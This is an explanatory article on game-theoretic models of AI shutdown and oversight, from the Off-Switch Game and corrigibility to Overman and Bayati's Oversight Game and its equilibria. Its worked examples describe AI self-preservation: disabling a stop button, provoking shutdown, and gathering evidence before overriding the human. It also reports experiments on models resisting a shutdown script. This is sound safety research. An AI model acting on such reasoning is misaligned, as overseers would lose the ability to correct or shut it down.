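# The Oversight Game: deferral and shutdown decisions between a human and an AI under full information

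## Background: oversight as a game between two players

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is a mathematical model of a human supervising an AI system that can act without permission. The system has already been trained, and at each step its fixed behaviour produces a proposed action. The AI then either carries out the proposal ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"). At the same time, the human either accepts the proposal ("trust") or prepares to correct it ("oversee"). A correction, which may be a different action or a complete shutdown, happens only when the AI asks and the human oversees. The human cannot override an AI that plays, so safety in this model depends on the AI having a reason to ask.

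Several other models also address what would give a capable system a reason to let a person stop it. They all developed from an older puzzle about stop buttons.

### The shutdown problem

An AI system can have a reason to keep running even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stephen Omohundro's argument that a system cannot pursue its objective once it is off, so staying on helps it achieve almost any objective.

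An example with invented numbers shows how an AI can have a reason to disable its stop button. Suppose the AI will achieve 10 units of whatever its goal counts if it keeps running, and 0 if someone stops it. There is a 20% chance that someone will press the button, and disabling it reduces the total by 1 unit. The AI then achieves more on average by disabling the button (10 − 1 = 9 units) than by leaving it alone (0.8 × 10 = 8 units). The calculation is the same whether the goal is coffee or cancer research.

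An obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined this idea in *Corrigibility* and found that it can fail in two ways. Say the AI gets c units whenever someone presses the button and it complies. Leaving the button alone is now worth 8 + 0.2c. If c is below 5, the AI still earns more by disabling the button. If c is above 10, it does best by getting somebody to press the button, for example by behaving so alarmingly that the programmers have to. Between 5 and 10, this particular AI does neither, but only because sabotage loses it some reward. As that loss falls towards zero, the safe range shrinks to the single value c = 10, where the AI is indifferent between running and stopping. An indifferent AI has no reason to sabotage its button or to keep it working. Soares and colleagues could not show that any of the proposals they examined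 met all of their requirements.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement makes the task hard, since even a pocket calculator meets the first two. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, also meets them, as we can be fairly confident that it has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it. Thornley proves that the difficulty isn't limited to agents that maximise an expected quantity. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it that way, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. As Thornley allows, saying that a machine "wants" something can mean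 only that it acts as if it did, which is all the game models require.

The evidence on whether present systems behave like this is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave AI models a series of questions and told them partway through that the next request for a question would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The 2026 paper accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But it finds that most of the results for twelve of the models could just as well count against widespread resistance, and it questions whether such tests support a prediction of catastrophe. The mathematical argument concerns what an AI would have reason to do if it weighed its options in a certain way, and it leaves open how many existing systems do so.

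Soares and colleagues call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. Such an AI tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any systems it builds.

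Thornley's notion of a "shutdownable" agent covers only whether an AI shuts down when we want it to. The Oversight Game isolates a different question, whether an AI that is free to proceed will submit its proposal to a human first.

### States, rewards and value

These models take their terms from the study of sequential decisions. For example, suppose Ruth lives alone and cooks every evening. The *state* is whether her kitchen is clean or dirty when she starts. Her two *actions* are washing up afterwards and leaving the dishes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, such as "always wash up", or a probability for each action if she sometimes decides by tossing a coin.

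The *reward* is what one evening is worth to her. In a clean kitchen, it is 3 if she leaves the dishes and 2 if she washes them. In a dirty one, it is 1 if she cooks around the pile and leaves it, and 0 if she clears everything away. Tomorrow's kitchen will be clean if she washes up and dirty if she doesn't. In other problems the next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and the action taken. The word "Markov" refers to this property, and the whole construction is called a Markov decision process.

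Ruth cares about future evenings too, though perhaps less than about tonight. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks each reward by one more factor for every step of delay. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of all rewards after this shrinking:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and E is the average over anything random. With γ = 0.9 and a clean kitchen to begin with, always washing up is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Never washing up gives 3 tonight and 1 on every later evening, which is worth 3 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 12. With γ = 0.2, never washing up is worth 3.25 and always washing up is worth 2.5. The two policies tie at γ = 0.5. The person's choice therefore depends on her patience, even if her kitchen and tastes stay the same.

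Patience also changes how much an agent loses by being switched off. Overman and Bayati represent shutdown as an extra state that the process enters and never leaves. If that state gives no reward, entering it forfeits all the remaining value. If Ruth were banned from her clean kitchen for good, she would lose 20 if she is patient and only 3.25 if she is not. Thornley proves a similar theorem about AI agents, showing that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to prevent or cause the button being pressed later. This is a problem for designers because an agent usually needs some patience to be useful.

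### Two players

Now Ruth gets a flatmate, Tom. Both cook and can wash up, and the state of the kitchen tomorrow depends on what they both do tonight. This is a *Markov game*. The players share the states and the discount factor, but each has their own set of actions and reward function, and the next state depends on both players' actions. Each player's value therefore depends on both policies, so we can't evaluate Ruth's policy without knowing Tom's.

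The two reward functions may be unrelated, identical (a *shared-reward game*), or linked more loosely through a potential function, which is a single measure of both players' gains.

An example with a single decision shows the standard way to predict what players will do when each one's best choice depends on the other's. Ruth and Tom want to move a wardrobe, which takes two people. On Saturday morning they are out in town separately, without phones, and each either comes home to help or stays away. In the table, Ruth's payoff comes first and Tom's second.

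| | Tom comes | Tom stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth comes** | 3, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Ruth stays away** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *best reply* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If Tom comes, Ruth gets 3 by coming and 0 by staying away, so her best reply is to come. If Tom stays away, coming would be a wasted trip, so her best reply is to stay away too. The same is true for Tom.

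A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so that neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both coming is one. Both staying away is another, although it is worse for both of them: if Ruth alone changes her mind she ends up with −1, and so does Tom. (There is a third, in which Ruth comes with probability 1/3 and Tom with probability 1/4, each leaving the other exactly indifferent.)

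The bad equilibrium can persist even when both players want the same thing. If Tom's payoff for moving the wardrobe were 3 and both players lost 1 whenever either made a wasted trip, their payoffs would be equal in every cell. Both staying away would still be an equilibrium, because they would do better only if both changed their choices at once. An equilibrium is stable against a change by one player, but it may still be a poor outcome.

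The definition carries over to Markov games, with policies in place of single choices and values in place of payoffs. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their own value by switching to another policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. Learning algorithms often only get close to such a pair. Overman and Bayati use the usual term, ε-Nash equilibrium, for a pair in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε (epsilon) by switching.

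### What each player knows

So far, Ruth and Tom have each known everything about their situation except where the other was. Models of oversight differ mainly in what each player doesn't know.

One candidate is the state itself, since the human and the AI may observe different parts of the same situation through different instruments. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model this possibility in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They point out that the AIs whose shutdown people worry about most are also likely to have more sensors and faster computation than their supervisors.

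Preferences can be hidden too. A person usually knows better than a machine what she wants, even when she can't write it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human has this advantage, and their whole explanation of why an AI might defer depends on it.

The AI may know how good its own proposal is when the human does not. For example, a program that has read a large body of code may have found a flaw in its planned change that the manager who must approve it cannot find. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines this with hidden preferences, so each player knows something the other doesn't. A fact is *private information* if it affects the payoffs and only one player observes it. A game of *full information* has no private information, because both players observe the state and know the payoffs and the rules. Tong describes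 the Oversight Game as "a Markov game under full information".

Ruth and Tom have full information because each knows every number in their table and knows that the other does too. A player with full information may still not see what the other is doing right now. On Saturday morning, neither Ruth nor Tom can tell whether the other is on the way home, so each has to choose based on what they expect the other to do. Coming is worthwhile for Ruth only if she thinks the probability p that Tom comes is greater than 1/4, since 3p − (1 − p) is positive exactly when p > 1/4.

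Suppose instead that Tom can see the front door from a café and decides after Ruth does. If she comes, he joins her, because joining gives him 2 and staying gives him 0. If she doesn't, he stays where he is. Ruth can work this out beforehand, so she comes, and they avoid the bad outcome. The order of moves has changed, but the payoffs have not, and nobody has learned anything new about the wardrobe or anyone's tastes.

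In the Oversight Game, the AI and the human choose simultaneously at every step. Overman and Bayati argue that this is realistic because a human cannot watch every decision in real time, and so in effect decides in advance whether to be on guard, while an AI that waited for permission each time would be of little use for automation. "Oversee" therefore means being ready to step in, and the human chooses it without seeing whether the AI has asked. If she chose "trust" at that step, she cannot change her mind when the request arrives.

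When the AI has private information, the order of moves matters for another reason: a human who sees the AI's move before making her own can learn from it about what the AI knows. Under full information, she learns nothing new from a request for help because she already knows everything the AI could be reacting to.

The table compares the four models on these points. Overman and Bayati's variants of the Oversight Game all keep its simultaneous moves and give both players the same view of the state. These variants include an experiment with language models and a version in which shutdown is the only correction.

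| Model | What the AI knows | What the human knows | Who moves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Switch Game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Only probabilities for how good its action is for the human | How good the action is for her | AI first; the human chooses only if the AI waits; one round |
| Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati | The state, the payoffs and the rules | The state, the payoffs and the rules | Both at once, at every step |
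| Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, Garber and colleagues | The rules, the payoffs for each state and its own observation of the state | The rules, the payoffs for each state and her own observation of the state | AI first; the human chooses only if the AI waits; one round |
| Two-sided oversight game, Tong | The situation, the proposal and the proposal's quality, but not the human's values | The situation, the proposal and her own values, but not the proposal's quality | Both at once, in one round or many; the AI's choice becomes visible afterwards |

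## The Off-Switch Game: a robot unsure what the human wants

Soares and colleagues had at best made an AI indifferent to its stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot in their game has only the goal of doing what is good for one human. It doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats her use of the switch as evidence of what is good for her.

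### The value of asking

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0. Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a shared-reward game.

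Suppose a garden robot is about to cut down an old pear tree. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the owner wants more light in the kitchen and would be glad to see the tree go (U = +10), and a 0.4 probability that she is fond of the tree and would be very upset (U = −20).

| The robot's choice | She wants the tree gone (0.6) | She is fond of the tree (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | −2 |
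| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the robot had to decide without asking its owner, its best choice would be to switch off, and she would lose the light she probably wants. Asking her is worth 6 units more than switching off.

The same reasoning works for any probabilities. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring to her yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The robot can't see U and has to go by the average, E[max(U, 0)]. Without her it must settle on acting or stopping before it knows which is right, and the better of the two yields max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as Δ (delta), is the difference:

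Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. If the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, the gain is strictly above zero, because acting would sometimes do harm that the human would have prevented, and switching off would sometimes forgo a benefit that she would have allowed.

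Splitting the average in two makes the size of the gain easier to see. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where U is positive (0.6 × 10 = 6 for the pear tree) and L the expected harm from the cases where it is negative (0.4 × 20 = 8). Acting yields G − L and deferring yields G, so Δ is the smaller of G and L. A robot therefore gains much from asking only when serious benefit and serious harm are both realistic possibilities.

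All this depends on the human's choice following U. If lightning, rather than the human, might trip the switch while the robot waits, with a probability unrelated to the tree, then waiting yields some fraction of E[U], which can't be better than both acting and switching off. If that probability is one half, waiting is worth −1 to the garden robot, so it should switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why a designer who treats the human as a random part of the environment gets indifference at best.

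### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the owner choose wrongly with probability e, whichever way she feels about the tree. If she wants it gone, the robot gets 10 with probability 1 − e. If she is fond of it, the robot fells it anyway with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This stays above 0, the value of switching off, until e reaches 6/14, or about 0.43, so the garden robot would ask even an owner who was wrong two times in five.

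That case tolerates an unusual amount of human error. In general, deferring is worth G − e(G + L), and it is the best option only when e is below min(G, L)/(G + L). This limit is at most one half, and it falls towards zero as the robot becomes confident.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting, using an example adapted from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob's probabilities for what the booking is worth to her are spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she says yes to something worth 45 on average. The gain is only half a unit, so asking becomes worse than booking once the error rate exceeds roughly 1.2%. The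 calculation is the same whether Alice chooses badly, lies about her tastes, or says "yes" over a bad line and Rob hears "no".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem about information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Neth points out that a robot that defers does more than look at information, because it also gives up the choice. If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and staying free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book either way. So Rob can satisfy every condition of Good's theorem and still refuse to be bound by her answer. The conditions are also demanding. Neth notes that an agent can prefer to avoid information altogether if it gives extra weight to worst cases or is unsure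 whether it will revise its beliefs correctly.

A fixed error rate is a crude picture of a person, who is less likely to slip when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β (beta) measures how erratic the garden robot's owner is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows without limit her choice approaches a coin toss. At β = 10, she has a 27% chance of wrongly keeping a tree she wants gone and a 12% chance of wrongly having a tree she loves removed. Deferring to her is then worth about 3.4.

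For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and variance σ² (sigma squared), they then derive the gain exactly:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overrode it at random. The robot defers when it is unsure enough, and she is reliable enough, for the first term to outweigh the second. The Off-Switch Game gives an example of the opposite extreme, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch.

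In simulations of a robot serving customers with varied tastes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but that the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. More uncertainty than that made it less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a discouraging sign for complex systems.

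### Humans of different types

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that this isn't quite game theory, which assumes rational players. They also thought the bell curve and the formula for human error were unrealistic. They instead used a standard method for games of *incomplete information*, in which at least one player doesn't know the payoffs. A chance player called Nature first draws the unknown facts, and the robot knows only the probabilities of the possible draws.

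Nature draws two things here, the value of U and the type of human. A "rational" human wants what is good for her, while an "anti-rational" one has the same preferences with every sign reversed, so she reliably picks the worse option. Because the human has only two options, someone who errs 10% of the time behaves exactly like a person drawn from a population in which one in ten is anti-rational. The robot has no conflict with a rational human but is in a zero-sum game with an anti-rational one, where each gains what the other loses.

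The robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers, whatever the shape of its beliefs. One is the probability that U is at least zero. Two more are the average of U when it is at least zero and the average when it is negative. The last two are the probabilities that the human is rational in each of those cases. Deferring is worth

P(U ≥ 0) × P(rational, given U ≥ 0) × (average U when U ≥ 0) + P(U < 0) × P(anti-rational, given U < 0) × (average U when U < 0)

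(The printed theorem uses "rational" in both halves, but the proof uses the correct wording.) If the error rate is e in both cases, the pear tree example again gives 6 − 14e.

The two kinds of mistake no longer have to be equally common. If the owner wrongly stops the robot 10% of the time and wrongly lets it go ahead 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5.4 − 2.4 = 3. Swapping the two rates raises this to 4.2 − 0.8 = 3.4, because felling a tree she loves is worse than sparing one she doesn't. An owner who approves everything out of habit never wrongly stops the robot but always lets it go ahead when she should stop it, so deferring to her is worth −2, the same as not asking.

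The game involves little strategy, because the human moves last and takes the option her type prefers. The analysis by Wängberg and colleagues mainly gives a more general way to do the robot's calculation. The five numbers are still the robot's own beliefs, and the result describes what the robot will do given those beliefs, which may be bad for the human if the beliefs are wrong.

### A robot that already knows

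The table below shows that the robot has less reason to ask about the pear tree as it becomes surer that the owner wants the tree gone.

| Probability that she wants the tree gone | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Gain over the best alternative | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
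| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the full-information case. The robot already knows U, so it learns nothing from the owner's decision. If she never errs, acting and deferring both yield 10. If there is any chance she errs, acting is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot certain of U, deferring is a best choice only if the human is perfectly rational.

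A penalty for asking has the same effect. If a question takes time worth 0.1 units, the robot still asks at a probability of 0.99, where asking gains 0.2, but it stops once it is certain. Asking gains nothing in the last row, so even the smallest penalty is enough to stop it. In The Oversight Game, both players have full information and asking carries a penalty, so the AI needs another reason to ask.

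A robot can know the human's preferences exactly and still be uncertain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot may lack a fact about the world that she has, and may choose something she knows to be disastrous. Missing facts can therefore give a robot a reason to defer, just as unknown preferences can, although an AI may also observe things the human doesn't.

### What learning does to the incentive

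The main objection to the Off-Switch Game is that a capable robot won't stay in the first row of that table. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated this. In each round a human ordered one of ten actions, usually but not always the best one, and the robot used her past orders to estimate what she wanted before deciding whether to comply. As it learned, it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

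They didn't regard this as a failure, since the robot also served her better than one that always obeyed. They proved that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes, so a human who does make them loses something by insisting on obedience. On this view, the robot's incentive to defer disappears about as fast as the need for deference.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that the trouble can start before the robot has learned anything. If the AI expects to find out later what people want, it may do best to avoid shutdown now, gather all the evidence it can, and then act on its own conclusions. Suppose the garden robot's owner errs 10% of the time, so that asking her is worth 4.6. If the robot could instead disable its switch, spend the summer watching whether she picks the pears, and then decide correctly by itself, that would be worth 6 minus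 any loss from the delay. The robot disables the switch if the delay loses less than 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognized this gap themselves, listing as an important limitation of their game that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

The owner has little to complain about if the robot's conclusions are right, but they may be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that considers only one kind of human wish, for paperclips in people's favourite colour, and so needs humans only to find out which colour that is.

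A single programming error can have much the same effect. In one game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the robot counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action in either case, so nothing she tells it about which case holds will change its choice. Overall, the human loses 50 with a probability of 5%, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5, more than all the other outcomes add together. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. The 2016 guarantee fails here because it assumes that the robot reasons from correct probabilities.

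Russell replied, in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, that a properly designed AI would never become certain of something so wrong. It would start from weak assumptions that rule nothing out, and would keep asking permission for anything that might do harm until it was sure of the answer. It could reach the paperclip conclusion only if its designers had given every other human wish a probability of zero. He added that small errors would do little damage, since an AI whose picture of our preferences was 0.1% off would still give us at least 99.9% of what we could have had.

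Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection, answered that an AI stops asking well before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth collecting. He expects its best estimate at that point to be far from what people value. The two therefore disagree about whether a learning AI can end up with a mistaken view of human values that no evidence will correct.

Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out things the human cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included things the human did not care about erred towards obedience but still did well in the end. They therefore recommend a model that is too rich over one that is too simple. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If too many orders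 fit no preferences that the model can represent, the robot keeps obeying permanently.

This improves the odds, but a robot can pass the check and still be wrong. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It sees the human take the better one every time, records a perfect prediction, and after the trial period always takes the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot now permanently ignores shutdown orders. Russell's reply has a similar weakness, because it depends on the robot's starting assumptions being sound. Neth argues that writing those down is presumably as hard as writing down our preferences, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary. People mostly want an off switch for faults nobody foresaw, but a fault in the robot's beliefs about us can remove its reason to respect the switch.

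Carey would rather not depend on those beliefs. If the programmers hard-code his robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else, which gives the game an expected value of 0.9. This fails if the faulty robot finds a way to act where no shutdown order can reach it. He concludes that the switch should be a small module that engineers can check separately, and that the robot needs a slight incentive to keep it in place even when the rest of its programming is wrong. He thinks this design is feasible, but his attempts to create the incentive through the robot's rewards either failed or worked only when avoiding the switch lowered the robot's reward.

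## One dangerous action: the rules of the Oversight Game and its two equilibria

Carey wanted an off switch that keeps working when the rest of the robot's programming is wrong. Overman and Bayati likewise put the control outside the trained system. They leave that system unchanged and wrap a thin layer around it, in which a separate policy decides only whether to go ahead or ask a human. Because the layer has its own reward, it doesn't matter what goal the original training gave the system, as long as everything the system does has to pass through the layer.

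Overman and Bayati first presented the model in 2025 at ML x OR, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in a paper subtitled *Learning AI Control and Corrigibility in Markov Games*. The version for the ICML 2026 conference has a new subtitle and adds the experiment with language models. The model is aimed mainly at what the International AI Safety Report calls "passive" loss of control, rather than at an AI that fights its supervisors. Passive loss of control can happen because people come to trust a system more than it deserves, or because its decisions become too many or too complex for them to check.

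### What happens in one step

Suppose an AI assistant looks after the computers of a small online shop. It learned in training to free disk space by deleting large old folders. The owner has since forbidden it to delete anything without a backup. Now the disk is nearly full, and the largest old folder holds the only copy of last year's orders.

The base policy takes in this state and proposes to delete the folder. The AI and the human then choose simultaneously, and their two choices determine what happens to the proposal:

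| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The deletion goes ahead | The deletion goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The deletion goes ahead | A correction can replace it |

Overman and Bayati model the correction with an "oversight operator", a fixed rule that takes the state and the proposal and returns either an action or a shutdown. The human chooses only whether to oversee, and the operator determines what happens next. It can return the original proposal, so a human who oversees can still approve it. After a shutdown, the computer moves to a permanent off state. Otherwise, it moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action taken.

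The AI can propose a deletion it knows to be forbidden because the proposal comes from the old training. The new layer, which can take the owner's rule into account, then chooses whether to play or ask.

Under the strangest rule, in the top right cell, the owner can't stop the deletion if the AI plays, even when watching the screen and seeing it coming. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent highly autonomous systems that would be impractical or impossible to stop by force, and to isolate the incentives that would lead an AI to submit to oversight voluntarily.

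### A reward that both players share

The general definition lets the two players have different rewards. In their main construction, Overman and Bayati give both players the same one:

R = −L × [an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask × [the AI asks] − c_over × [the human oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. L is now the penalty for a safety violation (Overman and Bayati write λ_viol), and the other two numbers are the penalties for asking and for overseeing. Both players lose c_over when the human oversees, even though only she does the work.

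Overman and Bayati use only these terms because a supervisor can specify them. They give the example of an amateur programmer with a very advanced coding assistant. She can't tell whether its code is right, but she can check whether it follows a few simple rules, such as not deleting important files. The formula omits the reward that the base policy learned from, which may be unknown to her or too complicated to understand.

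"Full information" therefore requires only that the human know which actions count as unsafe. She need not know what the base policy learned to maximise, or whether a safe action helps with the task. The formula also does not reward finishing the task, so leaving the disk full counts the same as finding a different folder to delete.

### Why an AI with nothing to learn would ask

The garden robot had no reason to ask once it was certain what its owner wanted, because it could switch itself off if she was fond of the tree. The AI in the Oversight Game can't switch itself off, change the proposal or pick another folder. If it plays, the deletion goes ahead and both players lose L. Only the human can correct the action, and only if the AI asks and she oversees. The AI therefore has a reason to ask even though she can tell it nothing new.

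This reason disappears if the AI has another way out, such as halting. Suppose asking and overseeing each reduce the payoff by 0.1, while halting doesn't reduce it. Halting would be worth 0 and a corrected deletion −0.2, so the AI would always halt and never ask. The designers must therefore make sure that the layer leaves no other way out. Overman and Bayati acknowledge in an early version of their paper that enforcing such a layer on a highly capable system would be a significant technical challenge.

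If both players know that the deletion is unsafe, an ordinary program could detect and block it without a human. Overman and Bayati discuss this approach, known as shielding, and object that it doesn't give the system any internal notion of when to defer. This objection is weak for a single forbidden deletion, since a filter would prevent it without taking up anyone's time. A human is needed when choosing the replacement action takes judgement, for instance when somebody has to decide which folder the shop can spare.

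### Two stable ways to handle the deletion

The following analysis of a single dangerous state does not come from Overman and Bayati's paper, although it uses only their rules and their reward. It assumes that the correction is safe and that the future is equally good whichever action goes ahead. Both players then receive the payoff in each cell:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
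| **AI plays** | −L | −L − c_over |
| **AI asks** | −L − c_ask | −c_ask − c_over |

With L = 50, the penalty in Overman and Bayati's gridworld experiment, and both costs set at 0.1, the numbers are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Ask/oversee is an equilibrium. If the AI alone switches to playing, the payoff falls from −0.2 to −50.1, and the same happens if the human alone switches to trusting. In general, the AI has no reason to switch if L is at least c_ask, and the human has no reason to switch if L is at least c_over.

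Play/trust is also an equilibrium. If only the AI switches to asking, the human still lets the deletion through, and both players lose another 0.1. If only the human switches to overseeing, the AI still deletes the folder without asking, so she has no chance to stop it, and both lose another 0.1. Raising the penalty L, even to a million, doesn't change this, because a player who switches alone still can't prevent the deletion and still loses the extra 0.1. Both players can therefore know that the folder is irreplaceable and want to keep it, yet neither gains by switching alone.

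(There is also a third equilibrium, in which the AI asks with probability c_over/L and the human oversees with probability c_ask/L. With these numbers each does its part one time in 500, and the payoff is slightly worse than −50.)

### How much confidence asking requires

Let q be the probability that the human oversees. Asking costs c_ask for certain and prevents a loss of L with probability q. The AI therefore does better to ask when qL is greater than c_ask, or

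q > c_ask / L

Similarly, the human does better to oversee when the probability that the AI asks exceeds c_over/L. With a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1, both thresholds are 0.002. If the human oversees 1% of the time, asking gains 0.01 × 50 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If she oversees 0.1% of the time, asking loses 0.05 on average.

The thresholds rise with the costs. In the table below, asking and overseeing cost the same amount and the penalty stays at 50.

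| Cost of each | Payoff of ask/oversee | Payoff of play/trust | How often the other player must do its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −50 | More than 0.2% of the time |
| 5 | −10 | −50 | More than 10% |
| 20 | −40 | −50 | More than 40% |
| 30 | −60 | −50 | More than 60% |
| 60 | −120 | −50 | Never worthwhile |

When asking and overseeing each cost 30, ask/oversee is still an equilibrium, but it is the worse of the two because the costs total 60 and the loss L is only 50. A player who switches alone avoids a cost of 30 but causes the loss of 50, and the other player's cost of 30 remains. Ask/oversee is an equilibrium whenever L exceeds each cost separately, but it is better for the pair only when L exceeds the sum of the two costs.

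The base policy may also choose its proposal partly at random, and in Overman and Bayati's definition the players' choices depend on the state rather than on the proposal. If the base policy proposes the deletion with probability r and something harmless otherwise, the same formulas hold with rL in place of L. At r = 0.01, the expected penalty falls from 50 to 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 20%, so an occasional danger requires more confidence in the other player than a certain one.

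### The same trap in the whole game

The bad equilibrium, in which the AI always plays and the human always trusts, exists in the whole game as well as in a single decision, whatever the penalty, the discount factor or the number of dangerous states. If the human trusts in every state, no request ever leads to a correction, so asking doesn't change the actions taken or the states that follow. It only lowers the AI's payoff, so the AI's best reply is to play everywhere. If the AI plays everywhere, overseeing can't change anything either, so the human's best reply is to trust everywhere. In this equilibrium, the system behaves exactly as it would without an oversight layer.

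The loss can be large. If the base policy proposes something unsafe at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, this equilibrium is worth −50 / (1 − 0.99) = −5,000, while asking and overseeing at every step is worth −0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = −20. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives another repeated game with a shared reward, in which the gap between an equilibrium and the best joint policy can be arbitrarily large.

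The best joint policy is always an equilibrium in such games, because any change that helped one player would help both. Overman and Bayati's theorem about safety with the least oversight concerns a joint policy of this kind, and it doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium.

There can also be many equilibria in between. Suppose a task passes through ten dangerous states in turn, whatever the players do. In each state, they can settle on ask/oversee or on play/trust, and neither player gains by deviating alone from either pair. If neither player randomises, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria, and only one of them avoids every violation. In a state where the proposal is safe, asking and overseeing only reduce the players' payoffs, so both do best with play/trust.

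### Which equilibrium learners reach

Overman and Bayati rely on earlier proofs that two players in a shared-reward game will end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gradually improves its own policy. These proofs don't establish which equilibrium the players will end up near.

Learners in other shared tasks do get stuck. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (2023) gives the standard example, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Independent learners often settle for hares, especially if they sometimes try random actions. When one hunter tries for a hare, the other is left hunting the stag alone and learns that hares are safer.

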